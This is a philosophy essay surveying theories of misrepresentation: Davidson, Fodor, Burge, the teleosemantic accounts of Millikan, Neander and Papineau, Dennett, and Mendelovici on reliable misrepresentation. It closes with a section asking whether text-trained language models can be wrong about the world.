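Her evidence about babies includes a 1992 study by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Five-month-olds watched one toy and then another disappear behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they did not expect.

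Davidson could reply that these babies were only startled. A baby might expect two toys, see one and stare, without believing anything about its earlier expectation. Roskies thinks it is enough that the baby trusts what it sees over what it expected. But a predictive system can do that by giving more weight to precise input, without any idea of truth. Looking times therefore don't show that babies have beliefs about beliefs.

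However, the reply makes premise 2 harder to defend. The more understanding surprise requires, the less obvious it is that every believer must be capable of surprise. As Roskies points out, a creature presumably has to be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its own beliefs.

Couto (2022) thinks critics have misread Davidson, and that he meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. We may find it useful to say that a dog believes its owner is home, but that doesn't show the dog literally believes it. On this reading, Malcolm's dog may well have been wrong about the oak. The reading makes Davidson's position easier to accept but is hard to reconcile with his later essay "The Emergence of Thought", where he says outright that dogs "do not have beliefs".

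### Fodor's criticism of Davidson

Davidson argued that only communication provides a check on whether someone is using a language correctly. In a 2002 review of Davidson's essays in the London Review of Books, Fodor objects that correct and incorrect use can differ even if there is no check on the difference. Concluding otherwise would require assuming verificationism, which he rejects.

The objection is fair, but Fodor's remark about the frog is open to the same charge of verificationism. Davidson can reply, much as a defender of Fodor would, that the question is what gives a thought its content. He thinks nothing determines what a thought is about unless there is a second creature.

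*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes triangulation as explaining the source of the concept of objectivity. Davidson also uses it to explain which of a thought's many causes the thought is about. When a woman watches the news, the causes of her belief include the television set, the station, the reported events and, eventually, the Big Bang. Davidson holds that a thought is about the cause where the causal chain leading to one person's thought meets the chain leading to another's.

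Fodor poses a dilemma for this idea in his review in the London Review of Books. Suppose two people are responding to the same mouse. One may be thinking "pest" and the other "furry thing". To show that someone is thinking "mouse", we need to know what he would have thought if the mouse had not been a pest or had no fur. If such facts settle what he means, the other person is unnecessary, and if they don't, the other person can't help. Two people can also make the same mistake. Peter may take Paul to mean "mouse" because Paul says "mouse" whenever Peter thinks he sees one, while both are looking at balls of dust under the furniture.

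Fodor's dilemma is a good reason to doubt that triangulation fixes content. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that people get the *idea* of error from one another, but there may be other ways to get that idea. In a letter replying to the review, Richard Smyth writes that the pragmatists define falsity in terms of actions that turn out to be impossible. On that view, someone could learn what it is to be wrong by trying to do something alone and failing.

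"Rational Animals" discusses a creature who might do this. Arthur, invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss, hatches alone on earth and never meets anyone or learns a language. One day he heats a piece of metal, but it is no easier to hammer than before. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds.

Davidson agrees that the question is whether Arthur was surprised, but complains that Weiss's description takes the answer for granted. Some of Weiss's wording does. But Arthur changes the heat rather than just hitting the metal harder or giving up. He acts as if he had considered whether his rule about hot metal was false or the fire was too cool. A solitary creature that could behave like this would be strong evidence against premise 4.

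### Failed expectations and impossible results

Few animals do anything as impressive as Arthur, but the philosopher David Beisecker thinks that animals can be in error without having a language. On his view, roughly, an animal has expectations, and when one fails it can change what it expects next time. In doing so, it treats the old expectation as incorrect, even though it has no concept of a belief. This requires more than detecting a failure, which a gas boiler can do, but much less than Davidson requires.

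Couto mentions Beisecker while discussing vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. Young vervets often give the wrong call, and older ones seem to correct them. Couto replies on Davidson's behalf that the older monkeys may only be adapting their own behaviour, and that observation could never show otherwise. Davidson similarly thought that training a child or a dog by correcting its behaviour doesn't teach it that the behaviour was incorrect, any more than a plumber teaches a bathtub something by stopping it from overflowing.

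The bathtub is a poor comparison for an animal that learns by itself, because the plumber changes the bathtub, while a fox changes because its own expectation of a quack failed. Still, Davidson is right that the fox could learn this way without any idea of correctness. Beisecker's view is therefore most plausible as an account of error without understanding, rather than of a simpler kind of understanding.

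John Haugeland required something between the two in his essay "Objective Perception" (1996). He argued that to perceive objects as objects, a perceiver must be able to notice when an apparent result is impossible and refuse to accept it. In chess, for example, a bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour. If a player sees her only dark-squared bishop on a light square, she knows that it can't have got there legally. Perhaps she misread the square, or someone knocked the piece.

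On this view, recovery depends on standards for what can happen to things of a given kind. The woman who measures the Müller-Lyer lines, for example, knows that two lines can't be both equal and unequal in length, so she rejects one of the two results. The frog in the philosophers' story wouldn't treat any result as impossible.

But rejecting impossible results may not take much understanding. A supermarket's self-checkout machine stops when a customer scans a bag of crisps but puts two kilograms on the scale. It applies a standard and rejects violations, yet hardly anyone would say that it perceives crisps. Haugeland answered that a perceiver must also be committed to the standards and take responsibility for meeting them. That excludes the machine, but it also seems to exclude most animals. If he is right, the guppies would not see lines as objects at all, though the Müller-Lyer illusion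 affects them much as it affects people.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

People often learn from someone else that they were wrong. Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He knows a good deal about it, including that it can stiffen the joints and that it is better to have than liver cancer. When his thigh begins to ache, he tells his doctor that he fears the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so the patient can't have it in his thigh. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

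Burge says that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. One could instead say that his concept also covered aches in the thigh, so his belief may have been true. But then the doctor would have been talking about something else, and the patient, like Berg's man who calls a distant horse a cow, would have had no reason to accept the correction.

It doesn't follow that his readiness to accept correction is what makes him mean arthritis. Burge imagines the same man, with the same body and habits, in a community where everyone also uses the word "arthritis" for certain aches in the thigh. There he would be just as ready to accept correction, but his doctor would agree with him, and he would be right. Since his concept differs between the two cases and his readiness doesn't, the difference must come from what the people around him mean by the word.

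The case is a problem for the argument from recovery if only the patient's own dispositions count, because they are the same in both communities. It is less of a problem if help from others counts, since only one of the two doctors would correct him.

It also suggests why a doctor's help should count when a biologist's flashing light does not. The light stops the frog from snapping at pellets, but the frog doesn't connect the light with whether the pellet is a fly. The patient treats what the doctor tells him as a reason to give up his belief, and works out for himself that something else must be wrong with his thigh. Understanding that one was wrong may therefore be necessary for recovery that depends on experts.

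A person can have a concept without deferring to anyone about it, although deferring is good evidence of which concept he has. If a more stubborn patient said, "I use the word for thighs too," we would probably conclude that he meant something else. But if he said, "Doctors are wrong about where arthritis can occur," he would be disagreeing with his doctor about arthritis, which he can do only if he has the concept. In a 1986 paper, Burge imagines someone who knows that people regard sofas as furniture for sitting on but thinks they are really works of art or religious objects. He is willing to test his theory but doesn't defer to what everyone else thinks, and his false belief is still about sofas.

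Greenberg (2010) argues more generally, in *Thoughts Without Masters*, that most theories of content assume an *achievement view*, on which having a concept means being disposed to do something successfully, such as sorting things into categories or making certain inferences. The recovery requirement is a view of this kind, because it requires an ability to get things right eventually. Greenberg prefers a *responsibility view*, on which having a concept means being subject to a standard, even if one can't meet it. He thinks people can even have thoughts involving concepts that nobody fully grasps, in which case there would be no expert to correct them.

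The responsibility view easily allows for error, but it has to explain why someone is subject to one standard rather than another. The patient is plausibly subject to the standard for arthritis because he shares that word with his doctor. The frog doesn't share words with anyone. Unless its evolutionary history can set a standard for it, the responsibility view gives no reason to say that the standard is "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing".

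### Accuracy without the idea of error

Burge thinks a creature can make an error without understanding what error is. According to Bielecka and Miłkowski, he criticises Davidson's denial of animal representations as question-begging and over-intellectualised. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge himself argues that perception can be accurate or inaccurate in animals with no language and no idea of error.

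Burge's argument relies on perceptual *constancies*, the capacities to perceive something as having the same size, shape or colour while sensory stimulation changes. A lump of coal in bright sunlight can send more light to the eye than a white page in deep shade, yet the coal looks black and the page looks white. If vision only registered the amount of light, the coal would look lighter. Burge concludes that the visual state is about the surface, not the light, and can therefore be wrong about the surface. He contrasts this with simpler creatures, such as bacteria, which respond to stimulation without distinguishing it from its source.

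Frogs and toads have constancies too. The angle that an object takes up at the eye depends on its distance as well as its size:

| Width of object | Distance | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 10 cm | 5.7° |
| 2 cm | 20 cm | 5.7° |
| 1 cm | 20 cm | 2.9° |

A toad that went by the angle alone would respond the same way to the small object at 10 cm and the large one at 20 cm. But David Ingle, in experiments with frogs, and Ewert, in experiments with toads, found that at short distances the animals choose prey largely by its real size. To do that, they need information about its distance.

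Such information can be wrong. In 1977 Thomas Collett reported that toads wearing prisms, which altered the difference between the two eyes' views, misjudged the distance of their prey when they snapped. A natural interpretation is that these toads saw the prey at the wrong distance. A critic could say that the visual state was correct and the tongue responded to it wrongly, as with Sperry's frogs. But if the prisms also changed which objects a toad took to be small enough to eat, the error would be hard to attribute to the tongue.

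Perceptual constancies rule out some of the contents that recovery was meant to rule out. The argument from recovery requires some circumstance in which a system would treat two kinds of thing differently. An animal with size constancy treats small near things and large distant things differently, even when they cast images of the same size. This rules out the most modest content, "dark spot of a certain size on the retina", without requiring the animal to detect an error, learn from it or understand it.

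However, constancies don't settle what the frog's state means when it swallows the pellet. A pellet and a fly with the same size, distance and movement are alike in everything these constancies pick out. So the frog can be wrong about the pellet's size or distance, but that doesn't make it wrong to snap at the pellet. Burge could accept this, because he thinks perceptual content should be whatever the science of vision needs in order to explain perception. That science explains how a frog sees size and movement, and it doesn't obviously need to assume that the frog sees flies as flies.

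Constancy may also not be enough for perception, since even a camera can have it. A camera with automatic white balance keeps a white page white under a yellow lamp, and yellow walls can make it get the colour wrong. Burge could reply that the camera doesn't use the colours for anything, whereas a toad uses distance to catch food. That distinction is reasonable, but if Burge needs it, constancy alone doesn't explain why the toad can misperceive things.

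### What a defender of Davidson can say

Davidson's defenders can accept all these experiments. He allowed that a creature might tell colours and shapes apart, learn, and respond to new things as it had to similar ones, without entertaining a proposition. On this view, the prisms disrupted a mechanism that usually gets the toad's tongue to its prey, and nothing in the toad was false. Davidson made a similar point about a heat-seeking missile. A good explanation of its behaviour attributes beliefs and desires only to the people who built it, although an ignorant observer might think the missile itself wants to destroy an aeroplane.

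Nobody built the toad, though, and Davidson admitted that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than to ascribe attitudes to them. The obvious explanation here is that the toad's visual system estimated the distance wrongly. Anyone who denies that the estimate was inaccurate has to explain the pattern of misses some other way.

A defender might also use Davidson's claim that a creature's responses are similar only because somebody else finds them similar. If so, perhaps the scientists, not the toad, group different images together as images of things of the same size. But scientists also decide which organs to group as hearts, and hearts pump whether or not anyone studies them. Likewise, the toad's tongue misses the prey whether or not anyone compares that miss with others.

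Davidson's view is most defensible as a claim about concepts. In "The Emergence of Thought", he points out that mice are good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but denies that this gives them the concept of a cat. He thinks having that concept requires understanding that one can take something for a cat when it isn't one. The woman at the hedge has this kind of understanding, because she can think, "I took that cow for a horse." If only creatures with such understanding have concepts, the toad can't misapply one. But its visual state could still be inaccurate, so this version of Davidson's view doesn't show that misrepresentation requires an understanding of error.

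Davidson himself thought that we have vocabularies for mindless nature and for thinking people, but no good way to describe what lies in between. "It misjudged the distance" seems to describe the toad fairly well.

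## Errors that could never be corrected

A toad born with misshapen eyes might misjudge the distance of its prey every time and never be able to do better. Function-based accounts can count this as an error, because in biology a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even though it malfunctions and can't secrete any. The gland, like a heart that will never pump again, keeps its function because that function comes from what earlier organs of the same kind did for animals.

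This suggests an argument against any recovery requirement:

1. What a state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the systems that produce and use it.
2. Those functions depend on past selection or learning, not on what the system can do now or could learn to do.
3. So what a state represents doesn't depend on whether the system could come to apply it correctly.
4. Therefore, a state can be in error even if the system could never correct it.

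Anyone who thinks, as Fodor did, that present dispositions alone fix content will reject step 1. But function-based accounts require states of this kind to have been right often enough in the past to explain why they exist.

A trait can succeed often enough to be selected even if it succeeds very rarely. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, though fertilising eggs is what sperm are for. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, describes the fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach, which make it run when they detect fast-moving air. He takes the resulting neural state to mean that a predator is near, and thinks it is probably false most of the time. Suppose that each run uses 1 unit of energy and that running from a real predator saves the cockroach 500. If only one puff of air in 100 comes from a predator,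 100 runs use 100 units and save 500. Selection would therefore favour the state even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100.

Selection might even preserve a belief because it is false. Papineau imagines that most people overrate their own social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. The belief would then have a benefit that depends on its being false, which seems awkward for a theory that ties truth to function. He replies that the belief also has the function of guiding people towards what they want, which it can't do unless it is true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because she overrates her popularity will probably lose.

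### Why Millikan and Neander disagree about the frog

Function-based accounts agree that the frog's ability to learn doesn't affect whether it was wrong about the pellet, but they disagree about whether it was wrong. Millikan holds that the frog's state means "frog food", which would make the frog wrong, while Neander holds that it means "small, dark, moving thing", which would make the frog right.

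Millikan thinks every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, which uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, so the content of the frog's representation depends on what that mechanism needed in order to feed past frogs.

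But other things besides the presence of food had to go right. A fly might carry a disease, or a crow might be standing beside the frog. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the state should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the frog's eyes received information about infections and crows, which they don't. It isn't obvious that this reply works, because if most flies around the pond are healthy, a small dark moving thing is a fairly good sign of uninfected food, just as it is of food.

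Neander explains what the state represents by what causes it rather than by what uses it. On her theory, a visual state represents whatever selection favoured the visual system for responding to. Frogs' eyes never responded to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so.

Neander adds a condition to explain why the state represents the thing that reflected light into the frog's eye, rather than the light itself. Responding to the light was useful as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

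Neander therefore agrees with Fodor about the pellet, but her reason isn't that the frog can't recover. On her theory, a frog with a damaged thalamus makes a mistake when it snaps at its own leg, because its visual system didn't evolve to respond this way to things like legs. The damage may be permanent, and the frog may go on making the mistake until it dies.

Papineau thinks Neander is wrong to assume that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy animal's trait fail. In his view, a speck of mud can make a healthy frog misrepresent. Contents such as "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer" come into question because catching an insect helps a frog only if it then swallows and digests the insect. Papineau avoids these contents by looking for the most immediate effect that belongs to a part of the body as such. If oxygen doesn't reach the muscles, the lungs may be at fault rather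 than the heart, so the heart's own job is just to pump. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but can't digest it, its prey-catching system has still done its job. The state that guides this system therefore means "flying insect".

| Account | What fixes the content | The frog's state means | The pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | what had to be there for the tongue to feed the frog | "frog food" | error |
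| Papineau | what had to be there for the prey-catching system to do its own job | "flying insect" | error |
| Neander | what selection favoured the visual system for responding to | "small, dark, moving thing" | correct |

The content Neander assigns helps to explain how the frog's visual system picks out a target, which is what vision scientists want to know. The contents Millikan and Papineau assign help to explain why frogs that snapped at such targets left descendants. It isn't clear that one state must have a single content that serves both purposes.

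Dan Ryder's theory relies on learning during an animal's life. In its model of the cerebral cortex, each cell has several branches that receive different signals, which might be about barking, fur and wagging tails. The cell adjusts its connections until the branches tend to agree, which happens only if they respond to features that occur together in the world, as these do in dogs. If encounters with dogs tuned the cell this way, it represents dogs, and it is in error if a fox later activates it.

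Unlike Buckner, who looks at where learning is heading, Ryder looks at the encounters that have already shaped the cell. So he can easily say that someone like Henry Molaison, who lost much of his ability to learn, still had his old concepts and could misapply them. But it is unclear what Ryder's theory implies about the frog, whose brain has no cortex like ours and whose response to small dark moving things is presumably innate.

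Accounts based on functions may not be the only ones that allow error without recovery. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that Ryder's model can explain misrepresentation without functions, by considering how well a state sorts things into categories. Sober and colleagues point out that error is possible if a belief is about whatever it is positively correlated with. Suppose a fly is present 20% of the time in general and 60% of the time when the frog is in a certain state. The state is positively correlated with flies but wrong 40% of the time it occurs, whether or not the frog can improve. However, the state may also be correlated with "fly or pellet", so the disjunction problem remains.

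### The kimus and the snorfs

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show that function-based accounts can ascribe contents that seem wrong. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red things. Kimus with the mutation enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

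Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B means "red". But seeing red did not in itself help the kimus. Climbing helped them only when it led them away from snorfs, so on Millikan's theory B means something like "no snorfs this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one if it did. Pietroski says that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would eagerly join them.

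Millikan accepts that B is about snorfs. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. A tortoise, for instance, can't see that a plant is nutritious, but she thinks it can still represent the plant as food. Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion by arguing that a wish to avoid snorfs is a better reason for climbing a hill than a wish to see something red. Her argument seems weak, since people often climb hills just for the view.

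Neander's theory implies that B means "red", as Pietroski wanted, because selection favoured the mechanism for responding to red. Papineau thinks the answer depends on how much else a kimu can do. If it used B for many purposes, such as finding apples or avoiding blood, B might well mean "red". But if B only ever makes the kimu move to safety, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents safety. The distinction is reasonable, but Pietroski's kimus also enjoy looking at red things, so they aren't quite as simple as Papineau's reply requires.

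The kimu that runs towards the flag could give some support to a recovery requirement. It seems odd to say the kimu is wrong about snorfs when it couldn't tell a snorf from a sheep, and a recovery requirement would explain why. But Neander's theory explains the oddness just as well without requiring recovery.

### A coin slot in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, doubts that such questions always have a correct answer. His example is the part of an American drinks machine that checks whether a coin is a quarter. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state he calls Q. No such device is perfect, and this one wrongly accepts every metal disc of a certain kind, K.

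Now suppose that someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as an American quarter. (Dennett had this from a coin dealer, who told him that American mints struck the coins from the same stock.) The machine accepts exactly what it accepted before, but different things now count as mistakes:

| What someone puts in | In the United States | In Panama |
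|---|---|---|
| American quarter | correct | error |
| quarter-balboa | error | correct |
| disc of kind K | error | error |

The machine can't recover from any of these errors, and nothing inside it has changed. What counts as an error depends entirely on what people use the machine for. According to Dennett, if the local soft-drink franchise owner chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is right about the first one it accepts. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing yet.

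Many philosophers would agree with Dennett about the machine but, unlike him, say that people's thoughts have meaning in their own right. Dennett thinks natural selection designed us much as engineers designed the machine, except that selection has no intentions for anyone to discover. On his view, when the evidence supports more than one account of what a mechanism is for, "there is no fact of the matter".

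One of Dennett's examples comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Before people built churches and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that had such a pattern was another animal facing the viewer. So the symmetry detector's signal could mean "symmetrical pattern", "someone is looking at you" or perhaps "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thinks that once we know what the detector does and why it is useful, there is nothing more to find out about which meaning is right.

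If Dennett is right, the question about the pellet may have no answer, but many other errors are still definite. The machine is wrong about a disc of kind K whether its state means "American quarter" or "quarter-balboa". A frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand is wrong on all the usual readings of its state.

Dennett's view is harder to accept when applied to people. The woman at the hedge can say, "I took that cow for a horse," and it would be strange if nothing made this true. Dennett could reply that people give us much more evidence than frogs do. If the woman looks again and corrects herself, her correction rules out many rival accounts of what she meant.

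### If nothing is coloured

On function-based accounts, a creature can be wrong all its life only because its ancestors were sometimes right. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks that the ancestors could always have been wrong too. Some philosophers hold that nothing has the colours it appears to have. A ripe tomato reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, but on this view it doesn't have the simple, uniform redness we seem to see on its surface. If so, everyone who has ever seen a tomato as red was wrong in the same way each time.

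Mendelovici calls this *reliable misrepresentation*. She compares it to an exam that gives a student much the same score each time she takes it but doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. In a later paper, Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives three conditions. A state reliably misrepresents a property for some creature if:

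- the state represents that property;
- the creature is wrong whenever it uses the state to ascribe the property to something;
- it does so in regular circumstances.

The Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't meet the second condition, because vision often gets the lengths of plain lines right. If nothing is coloured, there are no comparable cases in which vision gets an object's colour right.

Reliable errors can be very useful. Someone who always sees her car as red can find it quickly in a car park, even if it isn't really red. Perhaps nothing is really sweet or bitter either, but an animal will still eat better if sugary things reliably taste one way and many poisons another. Mendelovici calls an error *clean* if it is useful in this way, lasts for generations and has a dependable cause.

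Function-based accounts can't allow for clean errors about colour. Colour vision helped our ancestors because it responded to how surfaces reflect light. If selection favoured it for that response, then colour experience represents how surfaces reflect light, and it is usually right. A function-based theorist could make room for error by claiming, implausibly, that the world used to be coloured and has since lost its colours. Even then, the error wouldn't last, because selection would continue to favour colour vision for responding to how surfaces reflect light, and colour experience would come to represent that instead of the lost colours.

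Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory has a similar problem. For an experience to mean "red", it must be true that if redness didn't cause it, reflected light wouldn't cause it either. But if nothing is red, reflected light causes the experience all the time even though redness never does. Fodor could reply that a law connects redness with the experience even though nothing red exists, just as unicorn horn might purify water if there were any. Mendelovici finds this contrived, because the actual connection with reflected light seems as strong as any that Fodor relies on elsewhere.

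### Does it matter if a theory rules this out?

Mendelovici doesn't claim that nothing is coloured. She claims that a theory of content shouldn't settle the matter. If we want to know whether Bigfoot exists, we look for Bigfoot or for its footprints. But on these theories, she argues, anyone could prove that redness exists without examining a single tomato:

1. I have experiences of redness.
2. Some of them occur in conditions in which such experiences are useful.
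3. If I have experiences of redness in those conditions, then redness exists.
4. Therefore, redness exists.

She also thinks that reliable misrepresentation could explain some patterns in people's behavior. We can pick out a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it is. But someone might infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the moon, where a three-kilogram dictionary is about as hard to lift as a half-kilogram book is here. Perhaps our sense of weight represents heaviness as belonging to the book itself, when it also depends on gravity. The experience would then be reliable enough for finding the book but wrong in a way that explains the bad inference.

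Artiga agrees that function-based accounts rule out clean errors, but he thinks critics exaggerate how much else these accounts rule out. He gives the example of a toad that grows up in a laboratory on nutritious pellets and is wrong about its food all its life. The example works only if the toad's state means something like "fly". If it means "frog food", as Millikan says of the frog's state, the toad is right about every pellet.

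Artiga sees no problem in ruling out clean errors. If a theory holds that a state represents whatever explains its selection, then saying that the state can't represent anything else just restates the theory. Mendelovici replies that a consequence can count against a theory however obvious it is. Her example is a theory on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. This implies that people can predict the future by imagining it, and nobody would accept the theory just because the implication is obvious.

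Artiga's answer to the proof of redness is better. He says we can't tell by introspection what an experience of redness represents. To learn that, scientists have to find out what explains the evolution of colour vision, so the proof depends on a good deal of evidence about the world. He adds that scientists often reason from an evolved response to facts about the past. For example, critics of the idea that humans evolved a fear of spiders point out that only about 0.1% of spider species are poisonous. They assume that such a fear would have evolved only if there had been enough dangerous spiders.

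However, if colour experience represents how surfaces reflect light, the proof shows only that surfaces reflect light, which nobody doubted. Philosophers who deny that tomatoes are red mean that tomatoes lack the simple redness we seem to see. So the two sides mostly disagree about what colour experience represents, and neither can assume its own answer. Mendelovici suggests that introspection, behaviour and studies of the brain could all provide evidence on this question.

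Artiga also says that if our colour experiences turned out to track nothing, they wouldn't be representations, so they couldn't be wrong. He admits that this view isn't attractive. It wouldn't often apply, because colour experience does track reflected light.

### Does learning physics count as recovery?

If nothing is coloured, nobody could ever use an experience of redness correctly, because there would be nothing red to see. The recovery requirement, read literally, therefore rules out this kind of error. But Macbeth recovered when he stopped believing in the dagger, without finding a real one. Someone could similarly stop believing that tomatoes are red. As Mendelovici observes, the thought that a tomato is *not* red could be true even if nothing is coloured.

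A person who learned enough physics and philosophy might reach that conclusion, but her visual system would not. Mendelovici imagines a planet just like ours except that things there are coloured. Tomatoes on both planets would presumably send the same light to the eye, so vision would respond to them in the same way. According to the argument from recovery, nothing would make the visual state mean "red" rather than "reflects light like a tomato". We could then conclude, without finding out whether tomatoes are red, that colour vision is not mistaken. That inference seems much too quick, for the reason Mendelovici gives against function-based accounts.

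A defender of the recovery requirement could say that people can recover from error through reasoning and science, and that this is enough. But many monkeys have colour vision much like ours and can't study physics. If our experience of a red tomato is mistaken and theirs isn't, then the content of colour vision depends on whether the perceiver can do science. That is as odd as saying that only someone with a ruler can be fooled by the Müller-Lyer lines.

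### Illusionism about consciousness

Some philosophers think that we make an equally persistent error about our own minds. A woman with toothache seems to be aware of a private, simple quality of painfulness, which no description of her nerves would capture. *Illusionists* such as Keith Frankish hold that her experience has no such quality, and that introspection, her awareness of her own mental states, misrepresents it as having one. They accept that she is in pain, in the sense that she is in a state that makes her wince and call the dentist. They don't expect the illusion to go away, and an illusionist with toothache presumably still seems to feel that quality.

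It is hard to explain how introspection could represent a quality that nothing has ever had. If introspection evolved because it tracks what the brain is doing, function-based accounts imply that it represents what the brain is doing, in which case there may be no illusion. Mendelovici favours the view that an experience gets its content from its conscious character, but illusionists can't easily use that view because they deny that experiences have that kind of conscious character.

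A more promising idea is that the content has parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that people can think about unicorns because they have concepts of horses and horns. Introspection might likewise combine "inner", "simple" and "directly known" into a description that fits nothing. Mendelovici grants that function-based accounts can allow for reliable errors of this kind, because the state gets its content from its parts. A recovery requirement could allow for them too if it applies only to concepts without parts, as Recanati's reply to Fodor suggested. The woman can correct her use of "simple" in other cases, even if she can never stop misapplying the whole description to her toothache.

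However, having a toothache doesn't seem much like applying a description. Perhaps introspection represents only that she is in a certain kind of state, which she can recognise when it comes back. That would be true, and the mistake would be in what philosophers have inferred from it.

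## Language models that cannot check their answers against the world

People who are wrong about colours or their own minds can still check most of their other beliefs, but some language models can't check anything they write against the world. A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, gives every possible next token a probability, adds one of the more likely ones, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

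In the most limited case, a model has learned only from text, its weights no longer change, and it has no search engine, calculator or camera. Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is" and the model adds "Sydney". The sentence is false, because the capital is Canberra, but perhaps the model only predicted, correctly, what people tend to write.

This second description has some mathematics behind it. Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which for a given piece of text is on average

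*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) · log *q*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is how often the word *w* comes next in texts of that kind, and *q*(*w*) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose "Sydney" comes next 60% of the time in careless forum posts and "Canberra" 40%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05 has a loss of 1.82. Training on posts like these would lower the probability the second model gives to "Canberra", the correct answer.

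### Wrong by whose standard?

The AI researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss this problem in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. "Interp" is short for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. Researchers often look for a pattern of activations that occurs if and only if horses are involved. Wentworth points out that if the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, its horse pattern will occur for cows too. Researchers may then conclude that the pattern has several meanings, when it has only one and the network is sometimes wrong.

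Petersen doubts that a language model's false sentences are errors of this kind. A false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents the world only because readers interpret it. The model itself must be wrong "by its own lights", and by that standard it may be doing very well at predicting the next token. Petersen and Wentworth suggest looking at what training selected an activation pattern for, as function-based accounts do. This gives a standard for error, but if training selected for predicting text, that standard may not be truth.

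A reader commenting on the discussion proposes a different test for misrepresentation. If a system's "horse" state makes it expect to see a horse when someone shines a torch, and it sees a cow, the system was wrong. If it expected brown fur and black and white patches to be equally likely, its state may just have meant "horse or cow at night". Buckner's fox was wrong about the decoy duck for much the same reason.

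A text-only model can have expectations like these. Suppose a story mentions a large animal behind a hedge, and the model's "horse" state makes "neighed" much more probable than "mooed". If the next word is "mooed", the state has led to a bad prediction. So the commenter is right that such a model can be wrong by its own standards. But the prediction was about what the author would write, and there may never have been an animal. The test doesn't reliably find the mistake about Australia either. If the forum post goes on to praise the capital's famous opera house, "Sydney" has led to a good prediction despite being the wrong city.

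Other commenters question whether a network needs a horse state at all. It could recognise horses well with many overlapping detectors, one of which responds to horses, cows at night and submarines. Later parts of the network might also correct a detector's false alarms, or the researchers' tools might have picked out a pattern that isn't the network's own detector. An activation pattern that seems to misrepresent a cow as a horse is therefore weak evidence that the network as a whole misrepresents it.

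### Can a model that has only read text represent Poland?

A model can't be wrong about Australia unless it represents Australia. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone doesn't give a model that kind of representation. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be convincing, but nothing connects the word "coconut" in them to actual coconuts.

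In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers whether shared structure could provide the connection, as it partly does for a map. In some language models, the activation patterns for "violet", "turquoise" and other colour words resemble one another roughly as the colours do. But such matches are easy to find. Patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, though nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore also requires that the model's later processing respond to the structure, and that the model's success depend on how well the structure matches the world.

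Some evidence suggests that models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular list of numbers to the activation pattern for a country. When they took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the pattern for China, the answer moved towards "Beijing". Across many countries, adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases.

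The second requirement is harder to test, because the model's success might depend on matching how people use words. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict text.

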